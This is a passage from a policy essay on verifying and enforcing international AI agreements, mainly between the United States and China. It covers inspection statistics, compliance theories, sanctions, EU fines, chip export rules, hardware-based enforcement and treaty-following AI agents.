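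*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. But many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

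A limit on training runs would need all three approaches. Monitoring devices would show which chips were working, proofs would show what the declared chips had done, and inspectors and whistleblowers would help find chips the state had not declared.

### How soon verification could work

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess how well states could verify different agreements now and after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which labs can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms may improve quickly, and governments will want to monitor even military and intelligence uses.

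| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

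The US-China incident channel is closest to the first row, although a state can't easily tell whether its rival has shared everything it knows. The understanding Bessent announced on human control of military decisions is closest to the last row, so compliance might be almost impossible to check even if the text is clear.

Harack and colleagues suggest installing simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run confidential checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed before. It recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will.

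MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which condenses an earlier report on verification, is more cautious. Existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. AI capabilities are also improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so an inspector might confirm that a lab tested the right model and still not know whether the model is safe. This makes a promise to run certain tests much easier to verify than a promise that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

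The same small group of specialists contributes to several of these reports, so they are less independent than they look. None of them reports a trial between rival governments. The five-year estimate is an informed judgment about equipment that engineers still have to build.

#### How much a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is hiding a training run. Its inspections would expose such a run 70% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was nothing to find. After a clean inspection, the chance of a hidden run falls to

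$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 3\%.$$

After an alarm, it rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 61\%.$$

Even if inspectors are right most of the time, almost two in five alarms would be false. The agreement should require a second check, by a different method, before anyone records a breach. Treating every alarm as proof would lead to many false accusations, but the agreement shouldn't demand certainty either, because inspectors could then record hardly any breaches.

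### Why the burden is unequal

Equal inspection rights can give two states very different amounts of information. Outsiders can learn a lot about labs in an open society like the United States without inspections, from companies' financial reports, published permits for power plants, and journalists' interviews with former employees. China reveals less about its labs in these ways, so a rival would learn more from an inspection there. An American negotiator may feel that the United States has already disclosed part of its share, while a Chinese negotiator may see trading ten visits for ten visits as a bad deal.

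This disagreement also arose in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed the plan as spying. The Soviet Union depended more on secrecy, and much of what its aircraft would have photographed in America was already public.

The methods also work better in some societies than in others. A whistleblower scheme depends on employees who trust the law to protect them and on reporters who are free to publish. It would probably expose more breaches at American labs than at Chinese ones, even if both committed the same number. Scores based on publications have a related bias. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at any of the three Chinese companies it graded, but this could reflect different disclosure habits as well as weaker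 safety work. Monitoring devices depend less on a country's politics, which is a good reason to use them when both sides must meet the same standard.

Monitoring also burdens the leader more than the follower. With the shares that Plan A assumes, the leader has ten times as many chips, so putting a device on every chip would cost it about ten times as much. It would also face more false alarms. If each site had a 5% chance of one every year, a leader with 100 sites would expect five a year, and a follower with ten would expect one every two years.

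An inspector who wants to copy methods would also gain more from the leader's than from the follower's. In Gan's game, the follower progresses mostly by learning about the leader's work, so an inspection that leaks information about that work could shorten the response window it was meant to protect. The follower worries instead that an inspection might reveal that it is further behind than its rival thought, or show the rival exactly which buildings to attack.

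#### When transparency threatens security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms at all. Monitoring has to make a state's weapons transparent enough to assure its rival that it is complying, but not so transparent that the rival could use the information against it. Let $t_a$ be the least transparency that would assure the rival and $t_s$ the most that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

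$$t_a \le t_s.$$

If $t_a$ is higher, better relations between the negotiators won't help, because any amount of transparency that satisfies one side endangers the other. Both sides keep arming, although each would prefer a limit.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. In Iraq, the clearest case, inspectors had to visit sites connected with Saddam Hussein's security services to rule out hidden weapons, and those visits could also help someone who wanted to overthrow him. His fear of this had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials.

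The argument explains why states have found some weapons easier to limit than others. Anyone could count battleships in a harbour, and the count revealed little about how to sink them. AI may be closer to the Iraqi case. Inspectors checking what a data centre is training may need to see code that would help a competitor, and those searching for hidden chips may need to enter military buildings.

There are two ways to make an agreement possible. One is to lower $t_a$ by choosing a rule that needs little information, such as a limit on computing power instead of capability. The other is to raise $t_s$ by controlling what inspectors see. Under New START, a country could put covers over the warheads on a missile, so the other side's inspectors could count them without studying their design. Similarly, a monitoring device that reports only "above the limit" or "below the limit" would let inspectors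 check a training run without seeing its details, if both sides trusted the device. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would keep inspectors from having to enter those sites.

This makes Coe and Vaynman's argument less conclusive for AI than it might seem. Engineers can build devices that change how much a check reveals, and negotiators can choose rules with that in mind. But if nobody builds them before a crisis, the two governments may have to choose between exposing their secrets and relying on each other's word.

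### What a high compliance rate proves

Suppose that verification worked and showed that almost everyone was complying. Political scientists disagree about how good that news would be.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, because negotiating a treaty takes years and governments seldom sign one that goes against their interests. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, a state's inability to do what it promised, or delays while economies and societies adjust. They therefore recommend clearer rules, better information and practical help, and see little need for penalties.

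George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that compliance is high because most agreements require states to do roughly what they would have done anyway. The more an agreement demands, the more each party gains by cheating, so the threatened penalty has to be larger too. Compliance with undemanding treaties therefore can't show that states would keep a demanding one without penalties.

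Suppose a lab would lose goodwill worth $10 million if it broke a promise. It would keep a promise that cost $2 million to honor and break one that cost $50 million. Someone who studied a hundred of the $2 million promises would find perfect compliance, and might wrongly conclude that goodwill is enough to make a lab keep the $50 million one.

The environmental treaties support both sides. Russia stopped making CFCs once foreign donors paid, which supports Chayes and Chayes. Kyoto's perfect compliance record fits the argument of Downs and colleagues better. The Montreal Protocol required a great deal of states and they complied, but it also restricted trade, so it is hard to say whether help alone would have worked.

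The AI scores have the same ambiguity. Vague wording accounts for some of the low White House scores, since the two scorers disagreed on a quarter of them. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as companies that train few models of their own. But companies did best where compliance burdened them least. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern, although it is less certain because the scores rely on public evidence.

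The missing Seoul frameworks don't fit either theory neatly. The duty to publish a document by a given date isn't ambiguous, and Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, can hardly claim it lacked the capacity. Writing the document also took little effort, so Downs and colleagues might have expected every company to produce one. Most likely, the consequences of breaking the promise were too small to justify even that effort.

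The retreat from pledges to pause is better evidence for Downs and colleagues' argument. The pledges required little of companies whose models were far from any threshold, but became burdensome as the models improved. Four leading labs weakened theirs at about that point. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative. Competition also grew over this period, so rising capability may not be the only cause.

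High scores on the existing promises are therefore poor evidence that labs or states would obey a limit on training. A better test would examine a promise that requires the party to give something up, compare the party's conduct before and after signing, and include parties that refused to sign. The 2026 White House Accord offers a chance to do this. If someone recorded each company's internal controls before the first deadline on 31 December, later scores could show which companies had changed and which had only described what they were already doing.

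## Responding to a breach

Once the evidence points to a breach, the other parties need a response strong enough to change the violator's conduct but not so drastic that nobody will use it. The table lists seven responses, from mildest to most severe. The speeds it gives are rough judgments for an AI agreement.

| Response | Who decides | Proof needed | How soon it can start | How it tends to fail |
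|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and help | Any party, or the agreement's own staff | A reasonable doubt | Days | A cheat uses the time to finish |
| Publicity | Any government, watchdog or newspaper | Evidence that outsiders can check | Days to weeks | The best evidence is secret, or the violator doesn't care |
| Loss of benefits, such as votes or access to shared models | The other parties, usually by a vote | A formal finding | Weeks to months | The violator's allies block the vote |
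| Fines on labs | A domestic regulator, subject to the courts | Legal proof against the company | Months to years | The breach earns more than the fine costs |
| Trade restrictions | Each trading partner | Whatever its own law requires | Weeks | Other suppliers step in |
| Countermeasures | The injured state | A breach it can prove if challenged | Weeks, or days in an emergency | The violator calls them a new breach and retaliates |
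| Force | The UN Security Council, or a state claiming self-defence | Near certainty | Hours to days | War, or a rebuilt programme that is better hidden |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in answer to another state's breach. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the injured state must normally first ask the violator to comply and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must be intended to bring the violator back into compliance. In 1978, France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by ordering a ban on some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The two governments agreed to arbitration just before the ban took effect, and the tribunal later found the American response lawful.

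Researchers disagree about how often trade restrictions work. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) counted at least partial success in 34% of 204 cases. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of that book and accepted only five. It attributed the outcome in 18 of the others to force.

Military force also has a poor record. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a secret nuclear weapons programme, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack made him more committed to getting a bomb. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which the United States and China can each veto.

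### How sure a government should be

The proof needed depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the accusation is true, $B$ the benefit of responding if it is, and $H$ the harm of responding if it isn't. A response does more good than harm on average if $pB > (1-p)H$, or

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

Suppose $B$ is 10 for every response. If a needless inspection causes harm of 0.5, a 5% suspicion justifies inspecting. If wrongly stopping chip deliveries causes harm of 10, the government should be at least 50% sure of a breach before stopping them. If attacking an innocent country causes harm of 190, the government should be at least 95% sure before attacking.

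In the inspection example from the previous section, one alarm raised the chance of a hidden training run from 10% to 61%. That is enough to justify sending inspectors and withholding chips, but far too low to justify an attack. A second alarm, from an independent method with the same error rates, would raise the chance to 96%. If both methods could be wrong for the same reason, it would be lower.

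### Matching the response to the cause

An undeclared training run could come from a state that can't supervise its labs, a lab that deceived its government, or a government attempting a breakout.

| Cause | Response that fits | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The state lacks inspectors or a working law | Money, training and a new deadline | Penalties that leave it with fewer resources |
| A lab broke the rules without the state's knowledge | Share the evidence with the state, which then stops and fines the lab | Sanctions on the whole country while it is helping |
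| The government ordered or protected the run | Stop chip deliveries, and let the other parties suspend the training limit | A long private inquiry |

The ozone cases described earlier fit the first two rows, since Russia mainly needed foreign money and China shut down its own rogue producers. Treating either case as a deliberate breakout would probably have made that country's government less cooperative.

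At first the other parties won't know the cause of a breach, but they can test for it. They can ask the accused state to halt the run and preserve the lab's logs within 48 hours, and offer technicians in case it can't do this alone. An innocent government loses little by agreeing, but one attempting a breakout would have to give up the run or refuse. Refusing both the halt and the technicians would be good evidence of a breakout attempt. The test is weaker when senior officials are protecting a favoured lab, because their government may stall even though it didn't order the run.

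### Whether penalties make treaties work

The broadest evidence on penalties comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), whose review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, covers 53 treaties. They searched for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They kept 224 studies from 24,096 records and pooled the results of the 82 of higher quality.

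To compare effects on outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the study converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average.

The researchers then compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. One of the researchers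 told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism.

Several things make that conclusion too strong as a guide for AI.

- **States choose which treaties to sign.** They may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, in which case penalties would go with compliance without causing it. This is an old dispute. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can attract states that were likely to comply and still constrain them afterwards.
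- **A z-statistic doesn't measure the size of an effect.** An effect of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.25 scores 4, while an effect of 10 with an uncertainty of 5 scores only 2. A large effect that is hard to measure can therefore look weaker than a small one that is easy to measure.
- **The meaning of enforcement matters.** The review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, grouped "naming and shaming" with fines and legal penalties. The researcher who spoke to Nautilus described enforcement more narrowly, as a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. The finding is therefore better evidence for formal penalties than for publicity.
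- **Penalties depend on evidence.** Transparency may do little alone but still be necessary for a fair penalty, and an average across treaties can't rule that out.

The review also found larger effects when states signed treaties than when they ratified them or when the treaties took effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating changes how governments think. But a government might also sign because it has already decided to change course, which would produce the same pattern.

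Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better, which is mildly encouraging for a pact between the United States and China. But none of the treaties in the review limited a technology that could give a cheating country a decisive military advantage. The lack of penalties is a poor reason to give up on a measure that requires little of either country, such as the incident channel. For a limit on training, however, the review adds to Downs and colleagues' case that penalties should grow with the temptation to cheat.

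### When the injured party is too small to punish

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a country that wins a dispute retaliate if the loser doesn't comply. The winner can normally raise tariffs on the loser's goods up to a value that WTO arbitrators set. This right is worth much more to a large economy than to a small one.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an online gambling industry. In 2003 it complained to the WTO that American restrictions on online betting broke US promises to open its market. It won on the main point in 2005, and a second panel found in 2007 that the United States had still not complied. Antigua asked for the right to impose $3.4 billion a year in trade retaliation. The United States put the damage at $500,000, and the arbitrators settled on $21 million.

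Tariffs would have been useless, because Antigua relied on American imports and its market was far too small for tariffs to hurt American exporters. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American copyrights, trademarks and other intellectual property up to the same value. The WTO gave final permission in January 2013, almost ten years after the complaint. American officials called the idea "government-authorized piracy" and warned that it would discourage foreign investment. More than a decade later, Antigua had not used the right and had received neither the market access it had won nor a settlement.

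The European Union got a very different result in 2003, after the WTO ruled against American tariffs on steel. The EU threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from states that mattered in the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the tariffs within a month of the final ruling. He gave other reasons, but the threat very probably contributed to his decision.

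The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can now avoid a binding ruling by filing an appeal, because no one can hear it. An AI agreement would need a fallback, such as a standing list of arbitrators whom no single party could block.

If each party to an AI agreement had to punish breaches alone, most could do little to the United States or China. One remedy is to let several states act on behalf of the injured one. Mexico proposed in 2002 that a WTO member should be able to transfer its right to retaliate to another, but the members never adopted the idea. Economic size would matter somewhat less in AI, because a few smaller economies control essential supplies. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan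 makes most of those chips. Either could do more to slow a large training programme than many bigger countries, though each would risk retaliation.

### European fines on model providers

Fines avoid some of these problems because a regulator imposes them on a company instead of a country. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models if it breaks its duties deliberately or through negligence, withholds documents, or refuses access to a model. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

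As far as is publicly known, the Commission had announced no such fine by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about compliance, since the Commission could impose one only from 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Under the Digital Services Act, another EU law, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A case that long against a model provider would outlast several generations of models.

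A company with revenue of $20 billion would face a maximum fine of 3% of that, or $600 million. If it expected a 30% chance of being caught and fined the maximum, the expected cost would be $180 million, and a breach worth more than that would be profitable. The fine is a weaker deterrent for a well-funded lab with no sales. A start-up that had raised $3 billion would face at most the Act's flat €15 million, about 0.5% of its funds.

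The Commission's stronger penalty is the power to restrict a model or take it off the European market. A lab that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe could lose far more from that than from a 3% fine. But the threat of losing market access would do little to deter a lab that trains a model for its own research or for its government. The state where such a lab trains its model has to be able to stop the run.

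American penalties are much smaller. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue.

### The enforcement clauses in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for far harsher responses. They expect nearly all countries to join a coalition led by the United States and China, partly in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that refuse to join or that cheat could face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these measures aren't enough, the draft allows coalition members to disrupt an attempt to build superintelligence.

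Disruption includes cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, milder measures come first. Under the draft, the parties also promise not to treat a permitted attack as a provocation or retaliate for it.

The main objection is that such an attack, meant as a safer alternative to war, could start one. A country outside the agreement would not have promised to accept an attack, and a member might break its promise. The danger would be greatest if the United States or China broke the agreement, because each has nuclear weapons and a veto on the Executive Council. The threat of force might also lead governments to put data centres underground or among civilians, where inspectors would find them less easily.

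Scher and colleagues would answer that the alternative is worse, since they think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. That belief raises the value of stopping a real project in the formula above. If the value were 1,000 instead of 10, and a mistaken attack still did harm of 190, a government should attack once it was 16% sure the project was real. If governments attacked at that level of confidence, about five in six targets would be innocent.

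Two governments with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether to attack, because one fears superintelligence more. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so knowing a data centre's size wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A drafter who keeps a clause on force should at least define in advance the evidence it requires, and require an independent body to confirm that evidence. Even that would do little to reassure a nuclear-armed government accused of a breach.

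### Chips as leverage

The United States already withholds chips, which is less dangerous than bombing them. Before the rule of 16 November 2026, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips appeared free to rent time on them abroad (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and demand for the chips rose in South-East Asia.

The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give a company headquartered in China or several other countries more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre that starts providing such access later also needs a licence, even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about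 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At the rate used earlier for MIRI's draft, 750 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit on training, and about four years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore does not prevent some runs that the draft treaty would ban, but it makes frontier training impractical.

#### Could the rule reward compliance?

A restriction gives a lab a reason to comply with a safety agreement only if compliance improves its chance of getting chips. Let $v$ be the value of the chips to the lab, $q_c$ its chance of a licence if it complies, and $q_b$ its chance if it doesn't. The incentive is

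$$v(q_c - q_b).$$

If the chips are worth $1 billion and the chance of getting them is 5% with or without compliance, the incentive to comply is zero, however severe the restriction is. If compliance raises the chance to 60%, the incentive is $550 million.

For Chinese labs, the rule looks like the first case. A company needs a licence because of where it or its parent has its headquarters, whatever its safety record. The stated aim in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to undermine such companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Licensing a careful Chinese lab to train one would defeat that purpose. Officials review applications case by case, so they could consider safety, but the published criteria don't commit them to doing so.

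The rule works differently for the five countries where the United States considers the risk of smuggling high, including Malaysia and Singapore. Officials reviewing licences for them consider the effectiveness of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. These governments can improve their access only by helping the United States restrict China.

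The European Union's rules on illegal fishing are a better model of a trade restriction that rewards compliance. The EU warns a country that fails to control its fishing fleet, then bans imports of its fish if it doesn't improve. When Thailand got a warning in April 2015, it knew what it had to do and that doing it would end the threat of a ban. It rewrote its fishing laws and began tracking its boats, and the EU withdrew the warning in January 2019.

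A chip agreement could use the same method. For example, the United States could license a Chinese lab to rent chips at an inspected data centre in a third country for twelve months, as long as the lab declared its training runs and passed safety tests. Renting suits this purpose because the operator could cut off access in a day, whereas sold chips are hard to recover. However, the reward would also strengthen the follower. In Gan's model, that shortens the time the leader has to respond to a breakout, so the licence would have to limit the amount of computing.

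#### Whether anyone would believe the offer

An offer to ease chip restrictions in return for compliance would do little if Beijing expects Washington to restrict chips anyway. The timing of the November rule, just before the Shenzhen meeting, won't have helped Beijing trust such an offer. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) cites analysts who listed the chip curbs among the threats to the détente.

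The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, and had backed a bill that would have given it more authority. If a court struck down the rule, the penalty and any reward based on it would disappear. The agency also maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. Companies that believed they had been complying may now find that they weren't, which would give them less reason to expect a benefit from compliance.

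The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This makes a bargain more practical, because Bessent, as Treasury Secretary, could discuss safety duties and chip licences together in the AI talks. But those talks are held alongside trade talks, and China might prefer to offer a trade concession instead of a safety one in exchange for relief.

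### Building enforcement into chips and AI agents

Engineers may eventually make some breaches impossible, which would remove the need to punish them. Aarne and Petrie study a security processor inside the casing of each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. Who holds the power to enforce those rules depends on what the processor is allowed to do.

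| What the processor does | Who holds the power | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reports how the chip is used | Governments, which still have to respond | They do nothing |
| Blocks uses that break agreed rules | Whoever can approve new rules | Rivals can't agree to update them, or a majority changes them unfairly |
| Lets an outsider switch the chip off | Whoever holds the key | Political blackmail |

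Requiring every major party to approve new rules would protect each from the others, but any of them could then block an urgent change. Letting a large majority decide would make urgent changes easier to pass but give outvoted parties less protection. Aarne and Petrie also consider a basic set of fallback rules that would protect minimum rights if the parties stopped agreeing.

Governments would have to trust the factories as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised chips through, the chance of testing at least one would be $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$. With 100 compromised chips, it would be about 10%. An illegal training run needs many chips, but stealing a model might take only one, so sampling would protect against illegal training much better than against theft. Where the devices only detect tampering,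 governments would still need a way to punish it.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents. An agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that required it to break a particular treaty. If a military planning agent refused to prepare an illegal cyberattack, nobody would need to discover the plan and punish it later. An agent might even keep a country's promise to share the benefits of advanced AI after that country no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

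Under a proposal for states to deploy AI agents that follow treaties, power would lie with whoever trained the agents, chose the treaty text and settled disputes about its meaning. Either the agents would interpret the treaty using the usual rules, or a special tribunal would interpret it. Other governments would still have to check that a state was using these agents and not secretly using others that would break the treaty if ordered to. A state might also insist on an emergency override, which it could use to cheat. The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later, so it would not stop a company from starting an undeclared training run.

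### An undeclared training run, from first evidence to closure

Suppose an agreement requires labs to declare any training run above 10^25 FLOP and have the model tested before using it. A private lab with revenue of $2 billion starts a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100 chips and tells nobody. The run will take about 34 days. On day 14, an engineer reports it to the agreement's inspection body. The table shows what happens next under two regimes, one focused mainly on help and the other on penalties.

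| Day | Facilitative regime | Punitive regime |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Inspectors privately ask the host state for an explanation and offer help | Inspectors notify every party and open a formal case |
| 21 | The state is questioning the lab | Other countries stop chip deliveries to the state, which orders the lab to halt |
| 30 | The state replies that the lab had split the run into four parts, each below the threshold | The state denies any breach and limits inspectors' access |
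| 34 | The run finishes | The run is still halted, about three-fifths complete |
| 75 | The state bans splitting, and the lab declares the run late | Lawyers are arguing over the logs |
| 120 | Testers have examined the model, and the case closes without a penalty | Inspectors find a breach, and the state's regulator fines the lab $60 million, or 3% of its revenue |
| 400 | | The lab loses its appeal and deletes the model, and chip deliveries resume |

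The facilitative regime finds out what happened and fixes the rule within four months. But the lab can finish its model, and other labs learn that they can declare a run late without penalty. If the government had secretly ordered the run, the private questions would have given officials the 20 days they needed.

The punitive regime stops the run on day 21, but it also treats a state that might have helped as a defendant and cuts off chip supplies to innocent labs in the same country. The next state that finds an undeclared run may hide it.

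A better procedure would stop the run quickly and take longer to assign blame. The state would have to halt the run and preserve the logs by day 16, with technical help if needed, but would not have to admit a breach. If it complied, it would have 14 days to explain. If it refused, the other parties could stop chip deliveries at once. The suspension clause suggested earlier allows 44 days for an explanation and an inquiry, so without an immediate halt this run would finish before the inquiry did.

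The lab should face a penalty even if its government cooperates, because otherwise splitting a run would be worth trying. It should also lose any head start, for example by having to delay its next large run. A smaller fine for labs that report themselves would help expose mistakes, if it is small enough. A lab with a 30% chance of being caught and fined $60 million would pay $18 million on average if it stayed silent, so if money is its only concern, it will confess only when the reduced fine is below $18 million.

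The agreement should state the conditions for closing a case, since rivals may otherwise keep a penalty in place for unrelated reasons. In this example, the inspectors would have to account for the computing the lab used and for every copy of the model. The lab would have to delete the model or pass the required tests, and the state would have to ban splitting and protect the engineer from retaliation. Chip deliveries would then resume automatically. If a copy of the model were missing, the case would have to stay open even after the lab paid its fine, because someone could still use or develop that copy.
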